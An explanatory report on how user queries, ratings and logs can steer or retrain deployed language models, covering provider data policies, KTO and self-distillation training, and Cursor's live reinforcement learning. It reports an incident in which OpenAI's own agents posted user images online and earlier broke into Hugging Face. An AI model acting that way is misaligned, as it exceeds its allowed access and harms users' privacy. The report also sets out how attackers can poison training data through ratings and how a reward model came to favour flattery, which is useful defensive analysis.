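# Can users train or steer a deployed AI model through their queries, and how do providers limit it?

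## What a query can and cannot change in a deployed model

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next word. Providers such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google run these models on their own servers and let people query them through a chat window, a coding tool or an API (an interface through which one program sends requests to another). A model that a provider has opened to users is called a deployed model. The core of the model is a very large set of numbers called weights. Training sets the weights, and they stay fixed while the model answers queries.

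Talking to a deployed model doesn't change its weights, so conversation alone can't teach it anything lasting. But providers keep many conversations and users' ratings of answers, and train later models on some of them. Some products also save notes about each user, and at least one coding tool can retrain its model on users' reactions several times a day. Whether a user can train a model therefore depends on how the provider uses and filters the conversation afterward.

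### One query from start to finish

Suppose a user tells a chatbot that her town's library now closes at six and adds, "Remember this for everyone." The software splits her message into tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. It adds these to the end of the context, which already contains her earlier messages, the chatbot's earlier answers and usually a system prompt, which is a set of standing instructions that she does not normally see.

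The model uses the context and its weights to compute how likely each possible next token is. OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed* gives the example of a sentence that begins "Instead of turning left, she turned", where "right", "around" and "back" are all plausible. The software picks one candidate with some randomness, adds it to the text and repeats the step until the answer is complete. Because of this randomness, the same weights can give two different answers to the same question, so a changed answer does not by itself prove that the model has learned something.

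*Training is not the same as chatting* (Willison, 2024) describes the model as a stateless function that takes in text, returns text, and keeps nothing for the next call. This holds even within one conversation. The chatbot can still mention the library's hours ten messages later because the model receives the whole conversation so far each time it answers. It may lose that information once the conversation exceeds the context length, the number of tokens the model can take in at once.

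Willison also quotes Jason Clinton, an engineer at Anthropic, who says the company loads one static file onto tens of thousands of identical servers, and the file never changes once loaded. All users of the product therefore query the same set of weights. A stranger who asks about the library a minute later might even reach the same server, but the earlier user's sentence would not affect the answer, because it is not in the stranger's context and did not change the weights.

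The chatbot may still reply that it will remember this for everyone. The model produces that reply because it is a likely response to such a request, so it isn't evidence that anything has happened in the system. The product may save a note to her account, which will affect only her. The provider may also store the exchange in an interaction log, which records prompts, answers and what the user did next. Willison thinks it reasonable to assume that providers log prompts for a time to meet legal duties and investigate abuse, whether or not they use them for training.

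Before her sentence can get from the log to the stranger, her settings have to permit training, the provider has to select the conversation, a training run has to include it, and the resulting model has to pass its tests and go into service. Even then, the model may not reproduce the library's hours. According to OpenAI, training adjusts the weights slightly to reflect patterns, and the model keeps no copies of the text. That is a little too reassuring, since the company also removes duplicate text from its data to reduce the risk that a model will repeat it. But a remark that occurs once is more likely to change the weights slightly than to become a fact that strangers can look up.

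### Training and steering

Here, training means any process that changes a model's weights. Steering means changing how a model behaves without changing its weights, usually by changing the text in its context. Removing that text shows which one has happened. If a user asks for short answers and then opens a new chat without that instruction, the model goes back to giving long answers. A model that its provider has trained to be brief will still give short answers in an empty conversation.

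Users can steer a deployed model only in their own conversations. An instruction in a prompt affects the conversation it appears in, while a saved note that the user is vegetarian affects all of that user's later chats. The system prompt affects every user, but the provider, or the company that built the product on the provider's model, writes it, and ordinary users cannot edit it. Most successful jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get answers that the model would otherwise refuse, change only the answers in the conversation where they are used, not the model that everyone else uses.

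Training a model does not always change it for everyone. A business can train a private copy that only its own staff use. People who worry about chatbots "learning" from them often confuse how a model is changed with whom the change affects.

How a model was changed matters most when someone wants to undo the change. In April 2025 OpenAI needed to reverse an unwelcome update to GPT‑4o, then a model in ChatGPT. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) recounts that staff edited the system prompt late on a Sunday night, which quickly softened the behaviour. On Monday they began restoring the previous version of the model, which took around 24 hours. A provider can do this only if it has kept the earlier version, and it also loses any improvements the update made.

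### How a provider changes the weights

Training starts with pretraining, which takes months. The provider gathers terabytes of text, much of it from the public internet, and has the model predict each next token, adjusting the weights a little whenever the prediction could have been better. The resulting model can continue any text plausibly but is poor at conversation.

Supervised fine-tuning comes next. The model trains on examples of good answers written by people or existing models, and its own answers come to resemble them.

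Preference tuning then makes the model more likely to give the kinds of answers people preferred. *Constraining Participation* (Cooper and Zafiroglu, 2024) describes the best-known method, reinforcement learning from human feedback. The model writes two answers to the same prompt, and a human rater picks the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns from many such judgements to predict how people would rate answers nobody has rated. Its predictions then guide further training of the language model.

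This kind of training tries to raise a score called the reward signal. Providers usually combine several signals. OpenAI says it considers correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer, among other things, and the weight it gives to each shapes the model's behaviour.

A small worked case comes from Cursor, a code editor that SpaceX bought in August 2026 and renamed Grok Build around the start of December, as Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports. One of its features, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit, and the programmer accepts by pressing a key. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its reward: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one that the user rejects, and 0 when the model shows nothing. If the chance of acceptance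 is p, showing a suggestion earns on average

0.75p − 0.25(1 − p) = p − 0.25,

which is above zero exactly when p is more than a quarter. A model that maximises this reward will make a suggestion when it has better than a one-in-four chance and otherwise stay silent. Nobody writes that rule into the model. The engineers choose the numbers, and the users' keystrokes supply the rest.

Those keystrokes are implicit feedback, which the provider infers from the user's behaviour. For example, keeping a code edit counts as approval, and an annoyed follow-up message counts against the answer. Explicit feedback is a judgement the user gives on purpose. In 2023, Cooper and Zafiroglu found three forms of it in ChatGPT: a thumbs up or down, a text box for comments, and a question about whether a regenerated answer was better or worse than the original. This report calls explicit feedback of this kind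 a "rating".

During training, the provider saves versions of the weights, called checkpoints, which it can test, release or restore later.

All of these stages depend on data, so an attacker can try to change what the model learns by placing examples in the training data. This is called data poisoning. A user can attempt it through conversations or with ratings that deliberately reward false or harmful answers. A lie told to a chatbot can affect what the model learns only if it gets into a training run.

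### The paths from a query to a change

The table lists nine ways in which text a user types can change a model's behaviour. A session adapter is a small set of extra weights that a product updates during one conversation and then discards. A safety classifier is a separate model that checks conversations for harmful content. The last column lists typical controls, which vary between providers.

| Path | What changes | Who is affected | How soon | What the user controls |
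|---|---|---|---|---|
| Current context | The text the model reads; no weights | The person in that conversation | The next answer | What to type; a new chat clears it |
| Saved memory | Notes that the product adds to later contexts; no weights | That user | Usually the next conversation | Reviewing, correcting, deleting, switching off |
| Session adapter | A few extra weights | That conversation | While it is going on | Ending the session; otherwise up to the product |
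| Customer's own fine-tuned copy | The weights of a private copy, or an adapter on top of the shared model | Everyone who queries that customer's version | When the customer's training job is done and the copy is in use | The customer picks the data; its end users depend on the customer |
| Logs used for training | The weights of a later shared model | All its users | Often months | A training opt-out; temporary chats |
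| Ratings used as reward | The weights of a later shared model | All its users | The next update that includes them | Whether to rate at all |
| Live reinforcement learning | The weights of the current product's next checkpoint | All users of that feature | Hours | A privacy setting |
| Safety classifiers trained on flagged chats | The weights of the classifier | Anyone whose chats it checks | When the provider next updates it | Very little |
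| Transcripts posted online and later crawled | The weights of later models, possibly from several companies | All users of those models | The next training run that includes the page | Whether to post; site owners can turn crawlers away |

Memory is a prompting technique, though it can look like learning to the user. The product stores a short note and inserts it into later contexts. Memories can also be used in training. According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, the company may use remembered information from personal accounts to improve its models while the setting "Improve the model for everyone" is on. Deleting a chat does not necessarily delete a memory that came from it.

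A customer's private version doesn't always need a full copy of the model, which can make it cheaper to run. Google Cloud describes a single shared deployment that adds a customer's adapter weights when that customer uses it, so many customers can tune the same model without affecting each other. In Google's tutorial *Fine-tune Gemini on Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform*, the customer trains Gemini 3.5 Flash on its own examples and gets a separate address for querying the tuned model. OpenAI is withdrawing from customer fine-tuning. Its *Reinforcement fine-tuning* page says the platform is closed to new users, and a notice quoted in the forum thread *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability* gives existing customers until January 6, 2027 to start new training jobs. A session adapter would apply the adapter approach to a single conversation. This is the only path on which chatting is itself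 training, and its effect ends with the chat.

Queries ordinarily change the shared model only when the provider logs them and later uses them for training. OpenAI trains on personal ChatGPT users' conversations unless they opt out, and it excludes business and API traffic by default, according to *How your data is used to improve model performance*. If a user who has opted out clicks thumbs down on an answer, the entire conversation may still be used for training. Anthropic likewise stores the whole conversation for up to five years when a user rates an answer, and it unlinks the feedback from the user's ID before using it.

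Opting out also affects only future training runs. According to Anthropic's *How do I change my model improvement privacy settings?*, switching training off excludes a user's new and stored chats from those runs, but does not remove chats from runs that have already started or from models already trained on them.

Live reinforcement learning shortens the wait before users' interactions affect the model from months to hours. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor does this for its coding model, Composer. The company collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current checkpoint, turns users' reactions into reward signals, adjusts all the weights, tests the result and releases it if the tests show no serious decline. One round takes about five hours. No single query alters the model that answers it, because each user's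 reaction is batched with many others and the old weights serve everyone until the new checkpoint replaces them. Users could keep their data out by turning on Privacy Mode, according to Cursor's *Data Use & Privacy Overview*, which predates the change of name.

Users have the least control over whether their conversations help train safety classifiers. According to Anthropic's *How Do You Use Personal Data in Model Training?*, the company may use conversations that its systems flag for safety review to train models for its Safeguards team, even if the user has switched off the training setting. Attempts to probe the chatbot for weaknesses may therefore become training examples for the system that detects such attempts.

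The last path, posting a transcript on a public forum or blog, bypasses the provider's account settings. OpenAI may use public posts for training after filtering out spam, hate speech and other unwanted material. The site's owner can block GPTBot, OpenAI's crawler, but the person who wrote the post usually cannot. A posted transcript can also reach strangers without any training, because a chatbot that searches the web may find the page and read it into someone else's context. The woman with the library news is therefore more likely to get it to other people's chatbots this week by putting it on a public web page than by telling her own chatbot.

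## Deciding which conversations and ratings may be used for training

Providers decide whether a conversation may be used for training mainly by the type of account it comes from. Most large providers train on consumers' chats unless the consumer opts out, and use business customers' data only if the customer agrees.

### The rules at six companies

Anthropic adopted this arrangement late. On August 28, 2025, in *Updates to Consumer Terms and Privacy Policy*, it asked users of its Free, Pro and Max plans whether it could train on their chats and coding sessions. Existing users had until October 8 to answer, and after that they had to choose before they could keep using Claude, the company's chatbot. If users agreed, Anthropic would also store their new chats for five years instead of 30 days. In *Claude.ai switches to opt-out consent model for personal data usage*, written for Open Terms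 Archive, a project that tracks companies' terms, Wheeler (2025) classed the change as a move from opt-in to opt-out. Before the change, Anthropic trained only on the chats of people who had switched the setting on. Now a user who accepts the terms without changing the setting has agreed to training.

GitHub, Microsoft's code-hosting company, changed the rules for its coding assistant Copilot on April 24, 2026. *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* states that GitHub will train on what individual users type, what Copilot suggests and the code around it, unless users opt out. Copilot's first models learned from public data and hand-written code samples. GitHub's reason for the change is that users accepted more suggestions in several programming languages after it added data from Microsoft employees. It gave no figures, but the argument is plausible because public code rarely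 shows a programmer rejecting a bad suggestion. GitHub does not train on stored private projects, but a snippet that Copilot reads while someone works on one can still go into training. Students and teachers with free Pro accounts are exempt, according to heise online's *Only with opt-out*.

Users who opt out of training can lose other features. In Google's Gemini app, the Keep Activity setting controls both training and saved chat history. According to Google's *Gemini Apps Privacy Notice* (2026), users who turn it off to opt out of training also lose the history and the link to Google Workspace, which includes email and documents.

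SpaceXSI, formerly xAI, lets people in some places use its chatbot Grok without an account. Under its *Terms of Service* (2026), users who log in can choose whether to contribute to training, while those who don't give the company full rights to train on whatever they type, where the law permits. According to an earlier FAQ (xAI, 2025), users who weren't logged in could not opt out in some regions outside the EU and UK.

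Meta counts people's interactions with its AI features as training data and continuously adds new ones. In November 2025, the fact-checking site PolitiFact reported that users cannot opt out. But in a copy of a Meta form, *Object to your information being used for AI at Meta*, the company promises people who object that it will not use their AI interactions to develop its generative models. The most likely explanation is that Meta offers the form only in some countries.

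The table gives each company's rules as of the date shown.

| Company and date | Consumer plans | Business plans and API | How a consumer opts out | Stated retention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Training by default | No training by default | Account setting or Temporary Chat | No period given |
| Anthropic, August 2025 | Training unless the user declines | No training by default | Account setting or incognito chat | Five years with training on, 30 days with it off; five years for rated chats |
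| Google Gemini, July 2026 | Training while Keep Activity is on | Other terms may apply to work and school accounts | Keep Activity setting or temporary chat | 18 months by default; 72 hours with the setting off; up to three years for chats that staff have reviewed |
| Meta, March 2026 | Training | No separate rule given | An objection form, apparently not open to everyone | No period given |
| SpaceXSI, October 2026 | Training unless a logged-in user declines | No training, according to the 2025 FAQ | Account setting or Private Chat | Up to 30 days after deletion, with exceptions |
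| GitHub Copilot, April 2026 | Training by default | No training | Account setting | No period given |

It is harder to find out which data a company actually uses than which data these rules allow it to use. Stanford CRFM, a university centre that grades AI developers on openness, gave xAI no points in its *xAI Transparency Report* for disclosing which user data go into its models.

OpenAI also encourages businesses to share some of the data that it otherwise excludes from training. The owner of an organisation's account can choose to share its API traffic. According to OpenAI's *Sharing feedback, evaluation and fine-tuning data, and API inputs and outputs*, some organisations that do so get up to a million free tokens a day on the larger models and ten million on the smaller ones.

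A business whose data isn't used for training should still ask what the provider stores. Axios' *SpaceXAI wipes customer data after Grok uploads sensitive information* (2026) mentions that Anthropic began keeping data from its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for 30 days for safety work, despite agreements with several enterprise customers to retain none.

### Exceptions to an opt-out

At OpenAI, a rating overrides the user's training setting. A lawyer who has opted out may therefore still allow a client's contract to be used for training by clicking thumbs down on a faulty summary of it.

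The other companies make similar exceptions. If a Gemini user has turned Keep Activity off and then sends feedback, Google collects that person's chats from the last 24 hours, including uploaded files and any material from connected apps, and trained staff may read all of it. The consumer version of Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?* describes a narrower exception, in which the company does not store raw content from connected services such as Google Drive with a rating unless the user has copied it into the chat.

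When an employee on one of Anthropic's business plans clicks the rating button, the conversation can be used for training even if it would otherwise be excluded. The owner of a Team or Enterprise account can remove the button, according to the commercial version of Anthropic's page. OpenAI's default is safer in the Playground, the API's testing page, where the feedback button appears only after an organisation's owner switches it on.

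Ratings also matter for security, because someone trying to influence the model can use them to pick out a particular conversation and mark it as good or bad. The provider may still discard that conversation. An opt-out protects people who want to keep their conversations out of training, but it doesn't stop someone trying to influence the model, who will leave training on. Anthropic unlinks ratings from user IDs, which protects honest users but makes it harder to notice when one person is behind many ratings.

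Anthropic can use flagged chats to train the models that enforce its usage policy, even if the user has opted out of training. Without this exception, people trying to get around those models could keep their attempts out of the training data by changing one setting. Google also lists updating safety classifiers among its reasons for processing chats, and its staff may review chats for safety even when the Keep Activity setting is off.

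When a system flags a harmless user's conversation by mistake, the user's opt-out no longer fully covers that conversation. More data from willing users could make such mistakes rarer, and Anthropic gave this as one of its reasons for asking in 2025 to use consumers' chats.

### The leak of 53 images

A provider that trains on conversations has to store them first, and stored conversations can leak. On September 25, 2026, OpenAI disclosed that its own AI agents, models that carry out tasks with tools such as a web browser, had posted 53 images from ChatGPT users online (Oreskovic, *OpenAI rogue agents leaked 53 images from ChatGPT users*, Fortune, September 25, 2026).

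OpenAI's agents put user images on image-hosting sites under unlisted links, according to *OpenAI's rogue agents leaked 53 user images and hit US agency sites* (Constantin, 2026). The agents had access to the images because OpenAI uses anonymised user data in part of its training, according to a Reuters article that The Jerusalem Post carried as *OpenAI investigates rogue AI agents after ChatGPT user images leaked*. OpenAI called this an inappropriate use of the data. It said the leaks happened before it added safeguards in response to an earlier incident in which its agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

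All the images came from accounts that allowed training. The Brussels Times' *OpenAI admits to posting ChatGPT users' photos online* (2026) says the users had agreed to this, but ChatGPT allows it by default, so some of them may never have looked at the setting. The newspaper also found it unclear whether 53 referred to images or users.

OpenAI had tried to anonymise the data. Constantin reports that it removes account details before training, then filters out names, contact details and account numbers. But a photograph can identify someone without containing any of these. OpenAI would not tell Reuters whether the images showed real people, and said it could not link them back to accounts. Anonymisation is meant to prevent such links, but it presumably also left OpenAI unable to warn the people whose images they were.

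The fifty-three images are a tiny fraction of what ChatGPT users upload, and the hosting sites have removed most of them. Measures against outside intruders would not have stopped this kind of leak, because the company's own models had legitimate access to the data and posted it. A provider therefore has to limit what data its agents can reach and where they can send it, as well as which employees can open the files.

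Collecting more data than a product needs makes any leak worse. In July 2026, Axios reported on a test in which Grok Build, a coding tool from SpaceXSI (then called SpaceXAI), uploaded 5.1 gigabytes of data for a task that needed 192 kilobytes. The chief executive, Elon Musk, promised to delete everything that users had uploaded until then.

### Whose data to accept

A provider has to choose whether users opt in to or out of training, whether to use data from open or verified accounts, and whether to train on all chats or only those that users have rated. The choice that best protects privacy can make it easier for a stranger to influence the model.

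An invented example shows why. A chatbot's users hold ten million conversations a month, and an attacker adds 1,000 of his own.

| Rule | Honest conversations in the data | Attacker's share |
|---|---|---|
| Opt-out, and 80% stay in | 8,000,000 | about 0.01% |
| Opt-in, and 10% join | 1,000,000 | about 0.1% |
| Opt-out, but only rated chats, and users rate 1% | 80,000 | about 1.2% |

The attacker will opt in if he has to and rate every conversation, so his 1,000 conversations stay in the pool under every rule while most of the honest ones drop out. His share of the pool is roughly a hundred times as large under the last rule as under the first. Even a small share might do harm, though good screening might make a larger one harmless. A provider that shrinks its pool to protect privacy also gives each remaining contributor more weight.

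The rules also affect how well the data represent the users. People who seek out a setting to help train a company's models are probably keener on the product than most. OpenAI's free tokens will appeal most to developers who watch their costs, and a developer can share one project and hold back the rest. An opt-out rule brings in a wider range of people, but many of them will never have decided whether to share their data.

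Users' chats also contain details about relatives and colleagues who weren't asked for permission. Naidu (2025) found in *Facebook now uses AI interactions to personalise experiences and ads* that Facebook's revised privacy policy covers information that other people give Meta's AI about a user. An account setting can't show whether people who appear only in someone else's conversation agree to the use of their details in training.

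Training only on rated chats lets the provider store far less, and each conversation comes with a judgement attached. But it also gives an attacker a larger share of the training data, and the people who leave ratings are unlikely to be typical, since someone who gets a decent answer and goes back to work doesn't leave one.

Much of the training data comes from consumer accounts, which a stranger can open in minutes. Business accounts would be safer, because these customers sign contracts, so the provider knows roughly who they are, and a stranger would struggle to pose as hundreds of them. But business customers also have trade secrets to protect and the bargaining power to keep their data out. GitHub earlier used data from Microsoft employees. Few contributors are easier to identify, but they all work for one company, and GitHub wanted its models to handle a wider range of work.

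Conversations held without logging in are the hardest to justify using for training. In some places these users cannot opt out, and the provider has no account history to help it tell a real user from a script. A provider could exclude these conversations and lose little except volume and data from some of its most casual users. It could also accept ordinary chats from new accounts but wait until an account has some history before counting its ratings, since a single person has the most influence through ratings.

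## Turning conversations and ratings into weight updates

Each record a provider selects for training contains a prompt, the model's answer and some trace of the user's reaction. Fine-tuning the model on those answers can make it worse. In *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3-4B, a small open-weight model, on answers that OpenAI's models had given to real users. Its score on IFEval, a test of following instructions, fell from 81.9% to 73.2%. Some of the answers came from an older, weaker model, and users had expressed dissatisfaction in more than half of the conversations.

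The provider therefore has to work out which answers to make more likely and which less likely. It can use ratings, what users write next, or what they do with the answer.

### Learning from a thumbs up or down

Preference tuning usually starts from a choice between two answers, but someone who clicks thumbs down has normally seen only one. *KTO* (Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues, 2024) proposed a method that can learn from such single ratings. Its full name, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, refers to two psychologists who described how people judge outcomes as gains or losses from a reference point.

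Like other training methods, KTO works by lowering a number called the loss. For a rated answer y to a prompt x, the loss is

λ − v,

where v depends on the rating:

thumbs up: v = λ₊ · σ(β(r − z₀))

thumbs down: v = λ₋ · σ(β(z₀ − r))

and r = ln [π(y ∣ x) / π_ref(y ∣ x)]. Training lowers the average of this loss over a batch of rated answers.

| Symbol | Meaning | Value in the example below |
|---|---|---|
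| π(y ∣ x) | The probability that the model in training gives answer y to prompt x | |
| π_ref(y ∣ x) | The same probability in a frozen copy of the model from before this training | |
| r | How much more likely the answer has become since then, as a natural logarithm; 0 means no change | 2 |
| z₀ | How far the model has drifted from the frozen copy on answers in general (a quantity called the KL divergence) | 0.5 |
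| σ | The logistic function, σ(a) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᵃ), which turns any number into one between 0 and 1 | |
| β | How soon further changes in r stop mattering | 0.1 |
| λ₊, λ₋ | The weights on thumbs up and thumbs down (λ_D and λ_U in the paper) | 1 and 1 |
| λ | Whichever of the two weights matches the rating | 1 |

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer that she has 60 days to return a coat. The policy allows 30, and she clicks thumbs down. Earlier updates happen to have made this answer 7.4 times as likely as it was in the frozen copy, so r = ln 7.4, or about 2. Then

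v = σ(0.1 × (0.5 − 2)) = σ(−0.15) ≈ 0.463,

and the loss is 1 − 0.463 = 0.537. Lowering r reduces the loss, so training makes the answer less likely. If one step brings r down to 1.9, the answer is 6.7 times as likely as in the frozen copy instead of 7.4 times, and the loss falls to about 0.535. A thumbs up would have pushed just as hard in the other direction, so a mistaken click does as much harm as a correct one does good.

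The rating applies to the whole answer. If the chatbot also gave the right address for returns, the thumbs down makes that part less likely too. Correcting this takes many ratings, including some for answers that contained the address and that users liked.

The reference point z₀ keeps training from lowering the loss on answers with a thumbs up by making a whole class of answers more likely, good and bad alike, because that would also raise z₀ and cancel the gain. Computing z₀ exactly would take too long, so the software pairs each prompt in the batch with the answer to a different prompt, averages the log-ratios and replaces a negative average with zero. When Ethayarajh and colleagues removed z₀, the share of school maths problems their model solved fell from 53.5% to 49.5%.

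The push weakens when r is far from z₀. Suppose a user gives a thumbs up to a 600-token answer with r = −60, meaning each token has become about 10% less likely on average. The push is then about a hundredth as strong as in the coat example. Ethayarajh and colleagues see this as an advantage, because a rating that conflicts so sharply with everything else the model has learned may be a mistake. They acknowledge that KTO could also fail to learn from a correct rating that the model needs.

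Products rarely collect equal numbers of good and bad ratings. The paper recommends choosing the weights so that all the thumbs up together count 1 to 1.5 times as much as all the thumbs down. If users leave 9,000 thumbs up and 1,000 thumbs down, each thumbs down should count six to nine times as much as a thumbs up. Each rating of the rarer kind therefore has more influence on training, including when someone leaves it to poison the data.

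In the paper's tests on models with 1 billion to 30 billion weights, KTO matched or beat direct preference optimization, a common method that needs pairs of answers. With one model, this held even after the researchers had thrown away 90% of the good examples. *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026) adapts the loss for models that write code. But Ethayarajh and colleagues used research datasets in which people had compared answers, and split each pair into one good and one bad example, whereas users of a product click for all sorts of reasons.

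Meta found users' clicks on the rating button too unreliable to use as a direct reward. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues, 2026) describes 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users often ignored the button when the model asked a clarifying question and clicked it on the final answer, so the model trained to predict ratings learned to favour long answers over questions. Users also tended to click at the end of a conversation, where flattery is common. The ratio of good to bad ratings differed between activities such as romantic role-play and image generation, so the predictor could predict ratings well by recognising the activity without judging the answer.

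Meta uses users' ratings indirectly. It takes prompts from users' conversations, has a model write several answers to each, and trains the chat model on the highest-scoring answer if the score is good enough. The score comes mainly from a model trained on paid annotators' judgements, but the ranking also takes into account how likely users are to give an answer a thumbs up. A user's rating can therefore affect which answers are chosen for training, but it does not directly determine how much the weights change.

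### Learning from the next message

Many users never use the rating buttons, but they do reply when an answer is wrong. In March 2026, Kleine Buening and colleagues published a method called self-distillation for training on these replies. Distillation normally means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. In self-distillation, the stronger model is the same model after it has read the user's next message.

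In one of their examples, a user asks for a yes or no answer to whether water is wet. The model answers "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that she wanted only yes or no. Training on this exchange takes four steps.

1. The software computes how likely the model was to write each token of its answer, given the conversation up to that point.
2. It adds the user's complaint to the prompt, labelled as a future message, and computes the probabilities of the same tokens again.
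3. For each token, it takes the logarithm of the second probability divided by the first.
4. It adjusts the weights to make tokens with a positive result more likely and tokens with a negative result less likely.

Suppose the comma after "YES" had a probability of 0.20 at first and 0.02 once the complaint was in the prompt. Its log-ratio is

ln(0.02 / 0.20) = ln 0.1 ≈ −2.3,

so training makes the comma less likely. One update might lower its probability only from 0.20 to 0.19, since each step is small. If the probability of "YES" rose from 0.5 to 0.9, its log-ratio is about +0.6, and training makes it more likely. The complaint therefore changes the part of the answer that caused it and leaves the rest alone or even strengthens it, which a thumbs down cannot do.

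The complaint isn't in the prompt when the updated model answers its next user, but if training has worked, the model still answers only yes or no. The model doesn't learn to write complaints, because the update applies only to the tokens of its own answer.

Irrelevant replies do little harm. When a user followed a request for an email with "What is 27*4?", the log-ratios for the email were all close to zero, because the question was irrelevant to how the model should write the email.

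For the main experiment, Kleine Buening and colleagues used WildFeedback, a selection from WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with OpenAI's models. The selection keeps about 3% of WildChat and favours conversations in which users complain or ask for corrections. About 6,000 of its roughly 20,000 conversations had no follow-up message. The other 14,000 yielded about 50,000 interactions, each with a prompt, an answer and a reply. The researchers trained four small models on them, then repeated the experiment for one model with 14,000 conversations picked at random from WildChat.

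The table shows the changes in percentage points. In AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard, another model judges the answers. MMLU-Pro tests knowledge and reasoning.

| Model | AlpacaEval 2.0 | IFEval | Arena-Hard, maths and coding | Arena-Hard, creative writing | MMLU-Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | +8.2 | +1.3 | −1.2 | −0.1 | −0.1 |
| Qwen3-8B | +2.6 | +1.1 | +1.5 | +2.5 | +0.8 |
| Olmo3-7B, after supervised fine-tuning | +0.9 | +0.4 | 0 | 0 | +0.3 |
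| Olmo3-7B, after preference tuning | +1.4 | +0.2 | +0.3 | +1.8 | +0.3 |
| Qwen3-8B, random conversations | +1.4 | +0.6 | −0.6 | +0.3 | −0.1 |

Most of the gains are small. IFEval has 541 prompts, so Qwen3-8B's gain of 1.1 points means it answered about six more correctly. Qwen3-4B gained most on AlpacaEval but lost 1.2 of its 9 points on maths and coding. Kleine Buening and colleagues think the method works best when a model already understands corrections well, which would explain why the larger Qwen model improved on every test. Random conversations still improved instruction following but slightly lowered the maths and coding score, so the choice of conversations matters.

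Many real users' replies give the model little to learn from. In *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2026) checked whether the user's first reply to each task was relevant, pointed to a fault, and was specific enough to act on. Only 50.4% of real users' replies met all three criteria, compared with 97.0% of replies from a simulated user. Results from simulated users may therefore overstate how much a model can learn from real ones.

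Even a clear reply may apply to only one person. Suppose a user asks for a 100-word explanation, gets 300 words, and replies that it is too long, that a comparison with cooking would help and that she would also like a poem. Every user who asks for 100 words should get them, but few want comparisons with cooking, and the poem is a new request. Li and colleagues separate these parts before training. One adapter learns the corrections that any good answer would need and changes the model's default behaviour. A second learns when an optional improvement is worth adding. On every test, the second adapter altered fewer than a fifth of the answers. With simulated feedback, ordinary self-distillation lowered the average score of Ministral3-14B, another open-weight model, from 49.8 to 48.7, while the selective version raised it to 53.2.

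Self-distillation can change a model quickly when all the training data come from one person. In another test by Kleine Buening and colleagues, a simulated user wanted short, casual answers suited to beginners. After 50 interactions, a judge model preferred the trained model's answers to the original's more than 85% of the time. The method could not assess whether the preference was good, and the researchers warn that it cannot by itself distinguish honest feedback from manipulation.

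### Faults that models miss without users

A provider could avoid much of this trouble if models could find their own mistakes. Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend tested whether they can in *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (September 2026). The researchers took answers to 500 hard questions and had a model plant a fault in each answer in four different ways, producing 2,000 faulty answers. One fault removed the condition from a database command, so it would delete every account instead of only the inactive ones. Two models then tried to improve each answer, once with feedback on the fault and once without.

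Gemini 3 Flash, the stronger model, fixed 86.3% of the faults without feedback and 95.6% with it. Another test used 1,000 complaints from real conversations, excluding those that reflected only one user's wishes, such as a request to make a pasta recipe vegan. In this test, feedback raised the share fixed from 70% to 89% for Gemini and from 26% to 53% for Qwen3-8B.

More detailed feedback helped more. In a smaller test with planted faults, Qwen3-8B fixed 49.2% of them without feedback and 59.5% when told only that something was wrong, which is roughly what a thumbs down conveys. It fixed 65.9% when told what the problem was and 80.8% when told how to fix it.

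Don-Yehiya and colleagues then asked a stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, to compare the two versions of each answer. In cases where only the version written with feedback fixed the planted fault, the judge preferred that version 80.9% of the time when Qwen3-8B wrote it, but only 54.6% when Gemini 3 Flash did. For real complaints, the figures were 54% and 34%. The judge often favoured improvements in style over the correction.

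"Can not detect" in the paper's title is too strong, since the judge recognised most of the weaker model's fixes to planted faults. The results for real complaints are less certain, because a model graded whether each fault had been fixed, and its grades agreed only weakly with those of human annotators. It also counted a fault as fixed if the new answer followed the user's correction, which might have been wrong. The researchers asked models to revise their answers but did not train any on the feedback.

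Still, a provider should be careful about letting a model choose which user feedback to keep. The judge was worst at recognising corrections that a strong model could not make without help, which are the ones a provider most needs from its users. Automated tests of a retrained model may miss the same improvements. AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard both rely on judge models, so the table above may understate or overstate what the models learned.

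### Live reinforcement learning at Cursor

Coding models are usually trained in simulated coding environments. Cursor also trained its Composer coding models on what real programmers did with the models' output because, as Jackson and colleagues explain, a computer is much easier to simulate than the person using it.

In March 2026, Composer's cycle took about five hours. It started with software in the editor that recorded users' reactions, and the tests before each release included the company's own CursorBench. The cycle could run several times a day because users typically responded within an hour of an edit.

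Cursor measured the results with A/B tests, which give some users the new version and others the old one. For Composer 1.5, the model's edits stayed in the code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups, and the delay before an answer fell by 10.3%. Faster answers may account for some of the drop in dissatisfied follow-ups. Jackson and colleagues do not report margins of error or how many cycles these gains took.

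The company kept the cycle short so that it could train each checkpoint on reactions to that checkpoint's own work. The reason lies in the formula it used for Tab, the feature that suggests a programmer's next edit. Let s be the current state of the code, a the suggestion, R the reward and π(a ∣ s) the probability that the model makes that suggestion. The direction in which to change the weights is

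∇J = average of R(s, a) · ∇ ln π(a ∣ s),

where J is the average reward and ∇ ln π(a ∣ s) is the change in the weights that would make the suggestion more likely. Good suggestions push the weights in that direction, and bad ones push them the opposite way. But the average must be over suggestions that the current model makes, and logs from an older checkpoint contain a different mixture.

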